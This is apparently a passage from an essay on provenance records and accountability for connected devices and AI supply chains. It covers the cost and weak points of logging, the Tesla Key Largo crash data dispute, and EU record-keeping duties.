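| Was the light red? | Camera footage stored in the car | Yes |
| Did the car detect the danger? | Provenance records of the model's outputs | No, it missed both the red light and the pedestrian |
| Why did it fail? | The car's update history and CloudVision's documents on training and performance | The model was seven months old and worked badly in low light |
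| Why was the street dark? | SmartLight's logs | CloudMap had reported an empty street |
| Why was that report wrong? | CloudMap's release schedule | A temporary update had damaged its data |
| Who else used the report? | CloudMap's access logs | EmergenSolutions |
| Why was no ambulance nearby? | EmergenSolutions's records | Its software had rated the area low risk and sent ambulances elsewhere |

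CloudMap's access logs allow a forward trace. The investigator had been asking about street lights, and the logs led to the ambulance.

EmergenSolutions replies that it had backup for CloudMap, because its rating also used data from CarNet's cars and the history of emergency calls. But CloudMap and the car data may have failed together, since CloudMap's error dimmed the lights and cars that detected pedestrians poorly in the dark reported few of them. The call history was no help on the day of a big event. EmergenSolutions had a procedure for adjusting it, but staff had not followed it for weeks and had never entered the sporting event. With the adjustment, an ambulance would have been closer.

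The parties still dispute who was at fault for the collision. The driver claims that a CarNet car could not have broken the traffic rules, but the footage shows that it did. CarNet admits that its system missed the pedestrian, but argues that the driver should have updated the software and watched the road, since automatic braking is only a last resort. CloudVision replies that its terms required regular updates and that it had warned CarNet about low light. It also had little way of knowing how cars used their stored copies of the model.

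The investigator criticises CarNet for letting cars run an outdated model and leaving updates to drivers, but concludes that the driver may also have been at fault and that the dim lighting may have contributed. The records show that the model was seven months old, but who should have replaced it depends on what each party had promised and what the law required of them. CarNet's contract required CloudVision to keep thorough records, which CloudVision used to argue that CarNet was at fault.

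## Do the proposed tools work, and has the law come to require them?

Real companies, unlike those in the fictional collision, must pay to keep records and may have good reasons not to keep them. Any records they keep may be wrong, hard to read or unavailable to the injured person.

### What recording costs

In *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (2017), Pasquier and colleagues measured how much CamFlow, the provenance system for Linux, slows other software by running the same jobs with and without it. With CamFlow recording everything, building the Linux kernel took 2% longer (442 seconds instead of 433), and a simulated email server took 11% longer. A web server handled 12% fewer requests per second. The worst result in the cloud tests was a 22% drop for one operation of the database Redis.

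Recording each event takes a little extra work, so programs that make many tiny requests to the operating system slow down most. Full recording doubled the time it took to look up a file's details, but that added only 0.39 millionths of a second.

A single fetch of Google's home page produced 12.45 kilobytes of provenance data. Leaving out directories and permission checks cut that by 20%. Compression can save far more, and colleagues of the CamFlow team used it to shrink provenance graphs to 8% of their original size. The graph still grows for as long as the system runs, which slows searches.

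Newer tools attach small recording programs to the Linux kernel through a mechanism called eBPF. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, tested several types of these programs on a 24-core machine, averaging ten runs. The most efficient type added 0.76% to processor time when recording network connections, 1.15% for launching programs and 8.12% for creating files. Each test recorded only one kind of event, so a full provenance record would take more processor time.

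Other recent studies measure how much recording slows AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling other software. The recorder in *Proof of Execution* (2026) adds about 2.7 milliseconds per execution. That is 65.9% of the time a minimal task takes, but 4.4% for a batch of 50 tasks running in parallel. *NovaFabric* (2026) reports a delay of about half a millisecond per call, plus a fixed delay averaging 4.56 seconds per run with full recording. The system in *Human--AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (2026) added no more than 25 milliseconds per exchange. Users who already wait seconds for a language model's answer would hardly notice most of these delays, though NovaFabric's fixed delay would be a nuisance for very short jobs.

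Records for the house with the self-opening windows should take up little storage. *Proof of Execution* gives a compressed size of about 1.1 kilobytes for a record of eight events. If the thermometer took a reading every minute and each reading led to a record of that size, a year's records would fill about 580 megabytes. But a server benchmark is a poor guide to the demands on a battery-powered sensor, which uses energy for every message it sends. *Proof of Execution* also leaves tests across several machines to a later paper, and much of the work in the house would be joining records from several companies.

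### Gaps and forgeries

Houssel and colleagues also compared eight provenance systems and five recording tools that such systems could use. Most could not guarantee that they captured every event or that the events they captured were genuine.

One weakness is that a program can ask the operating system to open a harmless file, then swap in another file's name after the recorder has noted the first but before the operating system acts. The record then shows only the harmless file. Houssel and colleagues count 282 of Linux's 407 system calls (the requests that programs make to the operating system) as vulnerable to this kind of trick. CamFlow should resist it better because it records at security checks deeper inside the kernel. But those checks were designed for another purpose, and earlier research had found that they could miss some data flows. The CamFlow team adopted a patch but did not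 try to prove that CamFlow's records were complete.

A company that controls its own machines can also switch the recorder off or replace it. Trusted hardware is supposed to reveal this. A processor with Intel's SGX uses a secret key to sign a statement about the software running in its shielded area. Outsiders trust the statement because only a genuine processor should have such a key.

In August 2018, a month after "Accountability in the IoT: Systems, Law, and Ways Forward" appeared, researchers published an attack called Foreshadow that could read secrets from the shielded area, including signing keys. Anyone with a stolen key can vouch for logging software that isn't running. Intel issued fixes, but researchers have since found other attacks, some of which use a device placed between the processor and its memory. Intel does not design SGX to withstand such physical attacks. This seriously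 limits its use for accountability, because the company under suspicion may own the machine and can open the case.

Tamper-evident logs rely on mathematics instead. They link single entries by hashes, much as a blockchain links its blocks:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the hash function. Changing entry 50 changes every hash from that point on. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes an AI research assistant that adds a line to a hash-chained log each time it acts.

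If the home-management company held the only copy of such a log, it could alter entry 50 and recompute all the later hashes, or delete the last ten entries. An outsider who received the latest hash every midnight could detect either change to an earlier day's log. But the outsider could not detect an entry that was false from the start, or an event that the company never logged.

### Who can read the records?

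Even a complete, genuine record may confuse the people who need it. The CamFlow team admits that the amount of data "can be daunting" and advises developers to start with a few programs.

In *Decision Provenance*, Singh and colleagues expect a householder to want little more than a list of the companies involved, while a regulator may need much more. They mention charts, questions in ordinary language, online games and comics as ways to present the records, and call for more research on which would help. They did not test any of these on users.

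Language models have since made it easier to build tools that answer questions in ordinary language. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025) describes a design for an AI agent that answers questions about a provenance database. With a similar tool, the householder could ask why the window opened. But the answer might be fluent and wrong, so an investigator would still need to check it against the database entries.

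### Reasons to keep less

If the cloud company behind the face-recognition door logged every false match that customers reported, the log would help its engineers improve the model. It would also help the injured aunt show that the company could have foreseen the break-in. Courts can penalise a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but that penalty gives the company no reason to create the log.

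*Decision Provenance* acknowledges that the records bear on responsibilities with possibly "onerous consequences", and that keeping them may bring further legal duties. It responds that records can also clear a company of blame. That should persuade careful companies, which expect their records to look good. But careless companies, which investigators most need to examine, have more to fear from accurate records.

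Detailed logging is also a form of surveillance. Even without photographs, the door's log shows when each member of the family comes home and when the house is empty. A burglar, a controlling partner or an employer checking on a live-in carer could use that information.

Norval and colleagues reply that records should be "contextually appropriate", meaning relevant to the kind of accountability involved, accurate, proportionate, and comprehensible to the people likely to need them. Singh and colleagues add that each organisation could keep its own records and restrict access to them, with exceptions for regulators in some circumstances. They also suggest summarising old records, but do not settle how long to keep them.

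These principles are sensible but can conflict. Norval and colleagues count completeness as part of accuracy, and a complete record of a home is hard to call proportionate. Relevance is also difficult to judge in advance. Before the pipe burst, few people would have thought the heating company's records had anything to do with a window. One compromise would be to keep detailed records briefly and preserve them for longer only after an accident, but someone would have to recognise that the accident matters before the records are deleted.

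### The crash in Key Largo

A lawsuit against Tesla shows how much can depend on one record. On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. McGee dropped a phone and bent to look for it while the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Claims Journal (2026). The car crashed into a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, as they stood beside the SUV.

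The car had made a "collision snapshot", which included what its cameras had detected. Electrek (2025), which accuses Tesla of a cover-up, reports that the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla within about three minutes. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally did. Yet for years Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the data.

In *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui describe how the plaintiffs got the data. About two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician said the data was corrupted. In 2024, the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained the computers from the police and brought in a hacker. The hacker searched a copy of the Autopilot computer's contents and within minutes found the data, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Testimony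 at the trial suggested that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the company's central copy, but Tesla said in court that the data had been on its servers all along.

The hacker turned the data into an annotated video for the jury. The video shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away, then a pedestrian at about 116 feet, and planning a path through the spot where the couple stood. At 62 mph, a car covers 116 feet in about 1.3 seconds. The two sides now agreed on what the car had detected but disagreed about what it should have done. Tesla's lawyer argued that the video showed McGee would have had plenty of time to react by watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending.

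In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, responsible for the rest. Tesla owed $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, although the plaintiffs had offered to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had intentionally withheld the data, but ordered it to reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of retrieving it. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) complained that the plaintiffs had used the dispute to suggest a cover-up. According to the motion, Bloom ruled that the handling of the data had no bearing on punitive damages, but still let the plaintiffs argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. If the dispute did sway the jury, it was costly for Tesla to fail to produce a record that its own lawyer called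 "amazingly helpful", and the company would have avoided the dispute if it had never made the record.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. That July, business groups disputed the jury's view of what the car should have included in a brief, *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). The plaintiffs wanted limits on where Autopilot would work, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The business groups say these features were not customary in 2019 and that the verdict will discourage innovation. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages, Electrek reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending.

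The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data and that the same recovery would be impossible today. Such restrictions can protect records from tampering but can also prevent claimants from obtaining them.

### What EU law now requires

The European Union has made some record-keeping and data access compulsory, mainly through the AI Act, the Data Act and the Cyber Resilience Act.

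| Law | Duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | High-risk AI systems must log events automatically, and the companies that supply or use them must keep the logs under their control for at least six months | 2 August 2026 for listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products, as originally enacted |
| Data Act | Users of connected products can obtain the data those products generate and have it sent to someone else | 12 September 2025 |
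| Data Act | Makers must design connected products so that users can easily access the data | Products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Products must record security-relevant activity, and manufacturers must document the main software components | 11 December 2027 |

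In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's logging duties until 2 December 2027 at the latest for listed uses, such as hiring and some biometric systems, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. If that postponement has been adopted, no company has to keep these logs yet in December 2026.

The duties also won't cover many connected devices. Software that opens windows at home is not on the high-risk list, and cars fall mostly under separate vehicle rules rather than the AI Act. The face-recognition door is harder to classify, because the Act lists remote biometric identification as high-risk but excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. If the door counts as high-risk, its log must include the input data that led to a match, which is what the aunt needs. Keeping the log for six months may not be enough, though, since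 the hacker in the Key Largo case found the snapshot five and a half years after the crash.

The Data Act is more useful to the owner of the house, who can demand the reading of 35 degrees from the thermometer company and pass it to an expert. The right may not cover the cloud company's prediction, because the Act distinguishes a product's data from information that a company infers from it. The Act also doesn't oblige companies to keep data. It gives the right to users, so an injured bystander would need help from the user or a court.

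The Cyber Resilience Act requires security logs, including records of who accessed or changed data. Users must be able to opt out. This choice partly addresses the objection that logs enable surveillance, but a householder who opts out may have no log after a break-in.

### From connected devices to AI supply chains

The collision snapshot could show what the car detected, but not why Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on that road. To find that out, an investigator would need records of decisions Tesla made long before the crash. Norval and colleagues extend the 2018 article's argument to such records and call their approach **reviewability**. They want organisations to design systems, and the work around them, so that others can review the whole process, including why a company chose certain data, how it tested a model and what it found in its risk assessments.

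Cobbe, Lee and Singh had developed the idea for automated decisions generally in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021). They divide the process into commissioning a system, building its model, using it to make decisions, and investigating it. In the house example, the first stage would include the home-management company's reasons for relying on a prediction service it could not inspect.

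Norval and colleagues suggest that even a simple record, showing that one organisation used another's AI service and passed the result to a third, could help a non-expert see where to look. Such records would reduce the readability problem, but they still depend on each company naming the others truthfully.

In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Cobbe, Veale and Singh extend the argument beyond physical devices to AI services that companies buy from one another and build into their own products. Each company can see only part of the chain, a limit they call the "accountability horizon". A small app developer may know its immediate supplier but not the firms behind that supplier's model.

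They also pay more attention to market power, since a few large firms provide many of the underlying services, often on standard terms that small customers can rarely change. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring the makers of high-risk systems and many of their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the makers need. The rule exempts most tools and components released under free and open-source licences.

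The companies in a chain would also need compatible records. *Decision Provenance* called for common standards in 2018, when a web standard for provenance had already been published. *K-Dense BYOK* cites a 2026 survey that found no shared scheme for what a record of an AI agent's work should contain.
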